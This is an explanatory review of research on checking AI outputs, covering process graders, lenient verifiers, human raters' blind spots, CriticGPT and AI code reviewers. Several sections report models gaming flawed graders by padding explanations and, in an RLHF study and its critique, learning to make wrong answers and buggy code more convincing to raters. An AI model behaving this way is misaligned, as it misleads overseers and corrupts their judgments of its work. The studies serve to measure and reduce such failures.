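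A grader can also compare each step with a complete reference solution, while an answer checker checks only the final answer. *ContextRL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for problems that combine images and text. Its reference solutions come from the same 32-billion-parameter model that does the grading, so any misunderstanding could affect both the solutions and the grading.

### How many flawed derivations graders catch

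The PRIME benchmark tests graders directly. Wang and colleagues started with more than 7 million problems, mostly from university textbooks and exams, and removed those without a checkable answer. They kept a reference answer only if at least one of three leading models also reached it. Various models then wrote solutions, and another model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each one eight times. The researchers kept only those on which its verdicts disagreed. Eighteen experts then labelled whether each answer was correct and whether the derivation supported it. The final set has 2,530 solutions.

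Graders did better on answers than on complete solutions. GPT-OSS-120B judged 89.99% of answers correctly but only 81.64% of solutions overall, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 88.56%. Graders did much worse when a solution had a correct answer but a flawed derivation. GPT-OSS-120B caught 45.92% of these solutions, Qwen3-8B caught 29.37%, and CompassVerifier, a model built for grading, caught 4.66%. The paper gives no figures on this subset for the strongest models. Because solutions were selected for the benchmark based on GPT-OSS-120B's uncertainty, it would probably catch more flaws in an ordinary sample.

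Even this imperfect grader helped in training. Wang and colleagues trained two models with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, once rewarding any correct answer and once also requiring a sound derivation.

| Average score on seven benchmarks | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on answers and derivations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.13 | 37.12 | 41.70 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 24.79 | 43.15 | 47.07 |

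Training on answers produced most of the improvement, and checking derivations added about four points. The gain wasn't uniform. The larger model rose from 28.85% to 37.14% on the 2024 AIME but fell from 41.26% to 31.60% on SuperGPQA, a test covering many graduate subjects. All these benchmarks score only final answers, so they don't directly measure whether the reasoning improved.

The researchers also found that graders with higher PRIME scores trained better models (R² above 0.92). But this result comes from five graders, and four of them are general models whose scores rise with their size. The larger graders may have trained better models for other reasons, such as being better at checking answers.

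### Lenient and strict graders

These experiments relied on experts or AI models to judge the reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can judge it exactly. A policy allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the user's role and earlier violations, and a model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible. The 124,416 possible combinations are few enough for the program to check them all and find every minimal reason, a smallest set of features that settles the decision whatever values the others take.

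The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers. Suppose three features form the only minimal reason and the model cites those three plus five others. The explanation's precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its score is 2 × 0.375 × 1/(0.375 + 1) ≈ 0.55. A grader that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives full marks, because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient.

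The researchers trained the same model against the exact score and against several faulty graders. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start. The table shows the first run for each.

| Grader used in training | Its own score at the end | True score at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact program | 0.932 | 0.838 |
| Checks only that the features are sufficient | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Ignores unnecessary features (recall only) | 1.000 | 0.692 |
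| Checks only the allow/block decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.456 | 0.641 |
| Uses an outdated policy | 0.619 | 0.875 |

The lenient graders, which on average scored explanations too highly, led the model to pad them with irrelevant features, an easy change that reliably raised the score. A strict grader, which scores too low, sometimes withholds reward from good explanations but doesn't give the model an easy way to raise its score. For the same amount of misranking that reached training, the lenient graders did about 2.3 times as much damage. The outdated policy did no harm, because it usually still ranked better explanations above worse ones.

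Strict grading can also do harm. The model trained on heavily misread features ended with the lowest true score in the table. But its grader also gave it a poor score, whereas the lenient graders reported success while the explanations got worse.

The grader that checked only the decision did no better than chance at choosing the better of two explanations. Nearly every attempt got the decision right, so 137 of 150 training steps had no effect.

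In further experiments with other models and software, the sufficiency grader again reduced the true score, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original set-up. The researchers couldn't explain why the drop was so much smaller. They used one type of task and models of up to 4 billion parameters, and trained several of the graders' models only once, so there is better evidence that the grader reduces the true score than there is for the size of the reduction.

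### Whether training on answers improves reasoning anyway

A grader that checks only final answers can still favour good reasoning if good reasoning reaches the right answer more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove this for GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. In large groups, the average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning and −p(α − β)/σ for unsound reasoning, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is greater than β, training on answers makes sound reasoning more common.

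If α = 0.9, β = 0.3 and half the attempts are sound, sound attempts average +0.61 and unsound ones −0.61. This is the noise model again, because an unsound attempt with a correct answer is a false positive, so β is ρ+ and 1 − α is ρ−. The same limitation applies. An unsound attempt with a correct answer gets +0.82, the same as a sound one with a correct answer, and training will reinforce it if the model can repeat it reliably. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a bias that happens to produce correct answers could be reinforced this way.

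Wen and colleagues' experiments address a dispute about a common measure, Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has the correct answer. Models trained with RLVR usually do better with one attempt, but untrained ones often catch up when K is large. Yue and colleagues (2025) therefore suggested that RLVR only increases how often a model produces solutions it could already reach. Wen and colleagues reply that many of the untrained model's correct answers are lucky. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), is also correct.

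On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained version of Qwen2.5-32B scored clearly higher on this measure than the original model at every K up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and training did not improve results on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

The weak point is the grader, an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each solution several times. The researchers confirmed some of its verdicts by hand, but on PRIME a different model of that size missed about 70% of the flawed derivations with correct answers. Repeated checks don't help with flaws the grader misses every time. In Wen and colleagues' own training run, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly on nearly every attempt after 180 steps, but a substantial share of those responses still had flawed reasoning.

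The other studies fit a weaker version of the claim. Mang and colleagues compared answer-only training with rubric training, not with the untrained model, so their results don't show that answer-only training makes reasoning worse. They suggest that rubric training produces much better reasoning. In the policy task, α and β were almost equal because even poor explanations came with the right decision, and training on decisions alone didn't improve the explanations. Training on answers probably helps reasoning when problems are hard to get right by luck or from memory, and helps little otherwise.

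### Agreeing on what went wrong

Process verification depends on graders recognising the same flaws, which is harder than agreeing on an answer. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026), native speakers of eleven languages and an AI judge assessed 179 solutions to word problems. Their agreement on whether the answer was correct was 0.932 on Cohen's κ, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For the answers the speakers considered wrong, the speakers and the judge also decided whether the model had noticed a necessary detail and then dropped or misused it, and their agreement was only 0.093.

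The category itself was usable, since a second group of native speakers agreed with the first at 0.659 on the cases both could decide. When Beesetty gave the same AI model the instructions written for the human reviewers, its agreement with the second group rose to 0.636, so the model's original instructions had caused most of the disagreement. All the reviewers saw the same example of the flaw, which may have helped them agree. The study also concerned wrong answers, which alert the grader to look for a mistake in a way that correct answers do not.

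Some of the supposed reasoning failures came from faulty questions. One problem described puppies "with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. The reference answer was still 89%, although the translated text supported 11%. Across 32 responses to two versions of this problem, the AI judge with its original instructions recorded a dropped detail as the model's error in 27 cases, while the two groups of native speakers did so in 4 and 8.

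## What human raters catch and miss

Human raters can object to problems that tests and answer checkers don't measure, such as a confusing explanation or hard-to-maintain code. But they have to notice the problem first, and a rating task may leave them very little time to look for it.

### The rating task

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives the full instructions for one such task. Crowdworkers read a prompt and two chatbot responses, then score each response from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The instructions leave the criteria to the raters, asking them to imagine they had sent the prompt and decide how happy they would be with each response. Raters earned £0.30 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, which works out at less than 84 seconds per pair, including the reading.

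A separate group of raters checked responses for specific errors by answering at least seven yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it contradicted itself or went off topic. Their instructions included looking up facts on Wikipedia or Google. They were paid £0.60 per pair of responses and typically spent less than three minutes on each pair.

Some flaws are obvious from reading the text. Raters agreed most on whether a response refused a reasonable request (0.94 on Gwet's AC1, where 1 is perfect agreement) and least on whether it contained a factual error (0.64), which takes much more work to check.

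A quick reading reveals few of the flaws in code. A programmer who reads Program B can see that one loop runs inside another, but has to know how long the lists will be, or time the program on a long one, to say whether that matters. To find the bug in Program C, the rater has to think of a list like [3] with target 6. To judge Program D, the rater has to know whether the code that calls it always sorts the list, which the output doesn't show.

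Other errors look correct to anyone without the right background. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes several that the researchers planted in short Python functions. One function calculates a part-year insurance premium using a fixed 365-day year, although the convention is to use the actual number of days. Another schedules aircraft maintenance only when flight hours and flight cycles have both reached their limits, although either should be enough. The reviewers were AI models, and they caught between 0% and 100% of the planted errors, depending on the function and the model. A human rater who doesn't know the convention can't catch such an error from the code alone.

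### How many approved outputs are flawed

Suppose that a share p of a model's outputs is flawed, that a rater catches a flawed output with probability d, and that the rater wrongly faults a sound one with probability f. The share of approved outputs that are flawed is then

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

If p = 0.2, d = 0.5 and f = 0.1, a rater who sees 1,000 outputs approves 100 of the 200 flawed ones and 720 of the 800 sound ones, so 100 of the 820 approved outputs are flawed, or 12%. If d falls to 0.25, the rater approves 150 flawed outputs and the share rises to 150/870, or 17%. Approving everything would give 20%, so a rater who catches a quarter of the flaws reduces the share only slightly.

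Faulting more sound outputs raises the flawed share if d stays the same. The maintainers described earlier approved 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted, which suggests an f of about 0.32. With d = 0.5, that f would raise the flawed share from 12% to 16%.

The effect on training is larger than these percentages suggest. In the noise model from the previous section, ρ+ is 1 − d and ρ− is f, so the gap in average reward between sound and flawed outputs is d − f. When d halves from 0.5 to 0.25, the gap falls by more than half, from 0.4 to 0.15. RLHF mostly uses comparisons instead of approvals, but a rater comparing outputs also can't penalize a flaw they haven't seen.

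Much therefore depends on d, which varies a lot with the kind of flaw and how the output presents it. OpenAI built CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code for raters, to raise d.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues tested whether an output's tone affects how many errors raters notice. Five models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, sometimes with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative or unsure. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers themselves checked a sample of 300 outputs for each type of error. The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error, excluding refusals.

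| Hidden instruction | Marked by raters | Found by the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters marked the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, which had the most. Even if every error they marked was real, they caught only about 57% of the flawed outputs in the cautious group, 21% in the group given no instruction, and 9% in the assertive group. The cautious outputs had fewer errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

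The researchers were testing their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their count isn't strictly unbiased. But the two counts for assertive outputs differ by a factor of eleven, which would take a very large bias to explain.

Raters also missed repetition more often when the wording was assertive, even though they can see this kind of inefficiency without looking anything up. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of the assertive outputs, while raters marked it in 1.2%. Raters gave longer responses higher scores, up to the length where repetition became a problem.

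In an experiment with 900 outputs, one group of raters marked errors and another gave overall scores. Refusals lowered the scores most. Factual errors, and errors in restating what the prompt said, lowered them much less. Raters had noticed all of these errors, so the ones that everybody missed probably affected the scores even less. A reward model trained on such scores would learn to penalise refusals much more than false claims.

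Raters also had trouble judging each quality of a response separately. The researchers sometimes showed them a response that belonged to a different prompt. Raters scored it lower than the other response over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they marked it as factually wrong more often, even though the instructions told them to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters form an early impression of a response and then judge its details to match.

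Instructions can change what an overall score reflects. Raters who first went through the list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely. A developer who wants scores to reflect running time probably has to ask raters about it.

Assertiveness and overall scores were strongly correlated (0.68), though this doesn't show which causes which. The researchers suggest that training on such scores makes models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same quality score. These models differ in many other ways, and the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

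Kabir and colleagues, cited by Hosking and colleagues, found a similar result for programming questions. 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors, yet people preferred its answers to human ones 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style.

### Dense answers, references and source labels

Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and many of their errors now appear in long, technical answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate several chatbots over three rounds of tasks. As the tasks became denser, evaluators relied more on surface cues such as fluent writing and missed errors in well-written answers. Plausible citations helped hide distorted content, and evaluators often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. Each round changed the scoring forms as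 well as the tasks, and the evaluators may also have grown tired, so this small qualitative study can't isolate the effect of density.

*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) gives more specific evidence about references. The researchers recruited ten scientists and engineers through NASA. Each expert chose three papers they had written and asked a question-answering system twelve questions about them. In a two-hour session, the expert first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist of possible errors.

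All ten experts noticed without help that the system had misinterpreted their work. Only one noticed invented citation details, and that was because the system had got the expert's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight found such errors according to the results table, although the text names only five. The experts always used the checklist after first reading without it, so some of the improvement may come from a second look. The system used Mixtral-8x7B, an old and fairly small model, so current systems may invent citations less often, but there is no obvious reason experts would be better at spotting the ones that remain.

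How closely people examine a text can also depend on who they think wrote it. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a practice only because it is traditional. People had written all 32 comments with AI assistance, but the researchers told different groups different things about the source.

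People were less critical of bad arguments when they thought a human had written them. Comments with a fallacy scored 3.35 out of 5 when the label named a human author and 3.37 when it said "human with AI assistance". They scored 2.53 when the label named an AI, which was close to the 2.40 they scored with no label. Sound comments averaged 3.84, and their scores hardly varied with the label.

People who saw either of those two human labels also finished about three minutes sooner, or roughly six seconds sooner per comment. Confidence was similarly high in every group, whether or not a comment contained a fallacy. The study also tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings stayed about the same across labels.

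This bias may have little effect when raters know that a model wrote both outputs. It could matter more when developers mix in human-written examples, or when somebody submits AI-written code under their own name.

### Time and expertise

Checking takes time, and even experts sometimes skip it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals, including AI-written reviews. One scientist commented that reading a paper's code would take too long to do regularly. When an AI reviewer found a problem in a paper's code that might undermine the paper's core data, another scientist wrote that a "human reviewer would not open up the raw code to find this out". These are individual comments, so they don't show how often reviewers skip the code.

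Expertise seems to affect which flaws people notice as well as how many, so someone who knows the subject and someone who knows how models fail may catch different errors in the same output. Before the study with ten experts, Martin-Boyle and colleagues had two scientists and a language-model developer label the problems in 68 answers about the scientists' papers. They recorded 49 kinds of problem. Both the scientists and the developer recorded 20, only the scientists recorded 15, and only the developer recorded 14. In one answer about testing a set of microphones, the scientist saw that the system had left out the main early test and confused the order of events, while the developer noted only that details were missing.

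Less experienced programmers can do well if they can test and repair the code. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), 917 students worked with AI-written code. The researchers had inserted small bugs into some of it, mostly local changes such as a different operator or number. Of 2,636 sessions, 89.57% ended successfully. That figure covers whole working sessions, so it doesn't measure how many students would have spotted a bug by reading the code once, as a rater might.

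### Training a model to win approval

So far the outputs have stayed the same while the raters or the presentation varied. Training on ratings also changes the outputs, and may make their flaws harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with about 150 hours of human evaluation. (They are a different group from the Wen and colleagues in the previous section.)

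One task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 4,000 words each. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and they had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They could consult the passage, but few people can read all of it in that time.

The other task used APPS, a collection of difficult programming problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write tests. For both tasks, raters earned more for correct verdicts, and the researchers had dropped people who did badly or carelessly in a practice round.

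The researchers compared these verdicts with gold labels, the answers they treated as correct. For QuALITY, the labels came from three to five people who had answered each question without a time limit. A program was labeled correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, about 34 per problem. As with any test suite, some of these labels may be wrong.

For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B against two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this kind of question, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' responses. For the coding task, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded DeepSeek-Coder-7B for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a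 few simple tests. It matched human verdicts almost as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

The table gives the false-positive rate, which is 1 − d in the formula above. It covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training | Rise in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
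| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Correctness barely changed, but overall approval rose by 6.0 points with the task-specific reward model, 9.4 points with the general reward model and 14.3 points for programming. If half of all programs were flawed and raters wrongly rejected a tenth of the correct ones, the APPS result would mean that the share of approved programs that were flawed rose from 25% to 35%.

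The raters were no less careful after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes for the reading task, and they spent slightly longer on the model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540). They probably had too little time for the reading task from the start, since they misjudged over 40% of the answers even before training, and random guessing would misjudge half. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, they misjudged 58.5%.

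The trained models' wrong answers had become more convincing. The arguments contradicted themselves less often, their fallacies were harder to see, and raters found the invented or selectively chosen evidence more believable. The programs had fewer obvious errors, such as reading past the end of a list, but were harder to follow because they had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Students therefore relied more on their own tests, and the flawed programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but it failed the first test a student tried.

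In a further experiment, the researchers used the gold labels as the reward. Correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not further training alone.

The raters judged only correctness, but their testing habits suggest they would easily miss slow code. In the pilot study, students wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. On a list of 100 numbers, Program B makes 4,950 comparisons, which take about 0.00005 seconds at the speed assumed earlier, too short a delay for anyone to notice.

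### The dispute over the training set-up

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF process. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and disputed this description in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*

The most serious fault was in the reading task. During training, the reward models received the question, the two answer options and the model's argument, but not the passage. They could not check the answer, so they could reward only how plausible the argument seemed. The original paper's appendix lists these inputs without the passage, but the paper never discusses the consequences.

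The model in training often lacked the necessary information too, because the code cut each passage to its first few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged 86–89% of the shortened ones insufficient to determine the answer. In most cases, the model therefore had to guess an answer and then argue for it.

The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged the dense style that students found hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programming.

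They corrected and reran only the QuALITY experiment with the general reward model. They first ran the original code and, as in the original experiment, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Then they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and had the model reason before it answered. With these changes, accuracy rose to more than 70%, compared with about 50% after the original training.

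The researchers also tried the new model and prompts with the passages missing or shortened as before. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the full passage to learn to answer correctly. But even without the passage, the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. Either the new model or the new prompts must have removed that pattern, and the researchers didn't test which.

Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation for the rerun, so they haven't shown how often raters would approve the corrected model's wrong answers. They also didn't correct the experiments behind the two headline figures, the 24.1-point rise with the task-specific reward model and the 18.3-point rise on APPS, even though that reward model also lacked the passage.

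They agree that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. But they object to treating these experiments as evidence of how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

The critique includes a reply from the original researchers, who say they withheld the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and that many developers shorten inputs to save computing power. They also point out that they never prompted or trained the model to deceive anyone. They stand by their conclusion that the misleading behaviour was unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

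The reply makes a fair point about raters with little time, but a reward model that never sees the passage is an extreme version of that problem, since the raters could at least look up part of the passage. The reading results are therefore good evidence that a model can learn to convince people when the reward model can't check the facts, but weak evidence about training in which it can.

The programming result is better supported, although its reward came from two simple tests rather than human ratings. False positives didn't become more common in the earlier experiment with leaky tests, but that experiment used smaller models and didn't measure whether people could spot the bugs.

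## Helping raters find flaws with critiques and running code

Raters often miss a flaw because they lack one piece of evidence, such as an input that makes the program fail. A model can supply that evidence in a written critique. A rater who reads in a critique that Program C returns yes for [3] with target 6 can confirm the bug in seconds instead of having to think of that list. Running the program also provides evidence, but only about the inputs tested. A third option is to have two models argue for opposing answers, which encourages each to point out weaknesses in the other's case.

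### A critic trained on planted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a critic built from a GPT-4 model. It was the first critic OpenAI tried on the data used to train ChatGPT. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes parts of the answer, and comments on what is wrong with each part.

One task was to write a Python function that opens a file only if it is inside `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's full path began with the text "/safedir", but the path `/safedir2/passwords` begins that way too. CriticGPT pointed out that similarly named directories would pass the check and suggested a safer function. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the task hadn't asked for anything else.

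To produce training examples, contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. In one example, the original code makes n separate empty lists. The altered version, `[[]] * n`, makes n references to a single list, so a change made through one appears in all of them. To keep the bugs subtle, contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

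The same contractors then ranked three model-written critiques and their own description of the bug. The researchers used these rankings for ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers.

Contractors who had planted a bug could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Without a known bug, they often disagreed about which critique was better, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. But CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

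For comparison, contractors from the same pool wrote critiques themselves. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time for planted bugs and 62.8% of the time for mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own.

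### What the 60% figure measures

Some contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), people with this help outperformed those without it 60% of the time. This means that another contractor preferred the assisted critique to an unassisted one 60.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure doesn't measure how often assisted reviewers judged the code correctly. It also covers only mistakes that an earlier rater had already caught, so it can't show whether CriticGPT helps with the ones raters miss.

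Contractors assisted by CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone, which scored 62.8% on the same measure. They mostly kept or deleted its comments and seldom added their own. This removed some invented problems but was unlikely to uncover many more bugs.

In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues used CriticGPT to look for mistakes in ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, 6% received similarly low ratings.

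This suggests that critiques reveal many missed flaws, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the 24% comes from answers CriticGPT had already flagged, and nobody independently confirmed that the contractors were right to agree with its critiques. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing problems the model invented.

The researchers also ran several experiments that directly measured how often contractors judged correctly, and the critiques didn't help significantly. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick which of two solutions to a hard competition problem passed the tests, without running the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find suitable pairs, but the critic, an early version, wrote only one critique per solution. They suspect this imbalance explains the result, but didn't test whether more critiques would have helped.

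The researchers also assumed that better critiques lead to better training labels and so to better models. They didn't test this because it would have required training separate models with and without the help, which they considered too expensive.

### The cost of false alarms

Critiques with more claims caught more bugs but also contained more invented problems and nitpicks. CriticGPT's critiques had many more of both than human critiques, though fewer than ChatGPT's.

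McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance between finding bugs and raising false alarms without retraining the critic. For each answer, they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest R + λh, where R is the reward model's score and h is the number of passages the critique comments on. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which find more bugs but include more false alarms. They don't know which setting produces the best training data.

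The formula for the share of approved outputs that are flawed shows the harm false alarms can do. For illustration, suppose again that 20% of outputs are flawed, and that help from a critic raises the chance of catching a flaw from 0.5 to 0.8 but also raises the chance of wrongly faulting a sound output from 0.1 to 0.25.

| Out of 1,000 outputs, 200 of them flawed | Without help | With help |
| --- | --- | --- |
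| Flawed outputs approved | 100 | 40 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 80 | 200 |
| Flawed share of approved outputs | 12% | 6% |
| Sound share of rejected outputs | 44% | 56% |

Help halves the share of approved outputs that are flawed, but raters who get it reject a quarter of sound outputs. It would still improve training, because the gap in average reward between sound and flawed outputs grows from 0.40 to 0.55. If raters rejected 40% of sound outputs instead, the gap would return to 0.40, even though only 8% of approved outputs would be flawed. In that case, checking only the approved outputs would make the help look much more useful for training than it was.

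### From a rater's aid to a code reviewer

OpenAI later built an automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains why CriticGPT wasn't suitable for everyday use. CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code, but a change to a large project may be wrong only because of code in another file. The new reviewer can read the whole project and run it. In tests with GPT-5, this access helped the model find more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms.

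The team deliberately gave up some bugs to get fewer false alarms, since developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments to maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

where each C is a benefit or cost. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. But if a correct comment saves only 5 minutes, it is never worth making, even when it is certain to be right. A reviewer designed this way will probably ignore small inefficiencies and untidy code, which tests also miss.

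Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from automated checks used to train models that write code, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more in training. However, they warn that a model trained too hard against such a check could become overly cautious. Accepting more false alarms fits the policy experiment described earlier, where lenient graders did more damage than strict ones.

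Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. This suggests that many comments are worth reading, but some authors may change sound code just to satisfy the reviewer. The figure also doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. The team measured how many known bugs it finds, but an earlier AI reviewer had found all of those bugs and humans had confirmed them, so the test excluded any bugs the earlier reviewer missed.

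The reviewer may be somewhat weaker on code written by Codex, which uses the same underlying model. Code authors acted on 46% of its comments on Codex's changes, compared with 53% for human-written changes. In the test with known bugs, it also found fewer in Codex's code, and its performance on that code fell faster when it had less computing time. Trębacz and colleagues nevertheless consider it similarly effective on both. They also warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

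### Better judgment or compliance

People who follow a good assistant's advice will be right more often even if their own judgment hasn't improved. Whether it has improved shows in the cases where the assistant is wrong, which researchers at Google DeepMind measured separately. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters to check facts in sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of several raters was right 71.3% of the time.

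The researchers then tried nine kinds of help on such difficult sentences, with about 72 raters in each group. Individual raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters the fact-checker's search results and selected quotations raised this to 73.3%, and no other kind of help produced a significant improvement.

When the fact-checker was right, raters who also saw its reasoning and verdicts were 86% accurate, compared with 71.3% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than raters without help. Quotations alone raised accuracy to 79.3% when the fact-checker was right and did not lower it when the fact-checker was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help).

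In a later round with the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set rose to 82.7%. Even the quotations no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence now lowered accuracy. A developer would therefore have to keep testing whether an aid still works.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a wider range of questions. People answered questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, after seeing its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points when the model's suggestions were correct, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when they were wrong. Most of the gain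 therefore came from people adopting correct suggestions, and little came from catching mistakes.

They also had GPT-5-mini split each question into smaller ones and pass the parts it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but made no difference on three sets of questions about detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions covered a conversation's topic but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

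Neither study involved code, but a failing input in a critique is more like the quotations than like a verdict, because the rater can run it and see what happens. A rater given only the claim that the logic is unreliable has little to check.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

An aid can look better than it is when raters reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. Suppose a critic wrongly claims that Program C is slow, and a rater rejects the program for that reason. The verdict is correct, but the rater still doesn't know about the bug, and the same complaint would lead them to reject Program A. To detect this, researchers need outputs whose errors they already know.

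*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that such outputs are scarce. Much of the earlier work used simpler tasks. For example, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that model-written critiques helped people spot about 50% more flaws in summaries. Studies of harder problems usually recorded whether the final verdict was right, but not whether the judge had found the actual error.

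FindTheFlaws contains long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or identified its errors. Some flaws were mistakes models had made on their own, while experts wrote others or checked ones that models had inserted on request.

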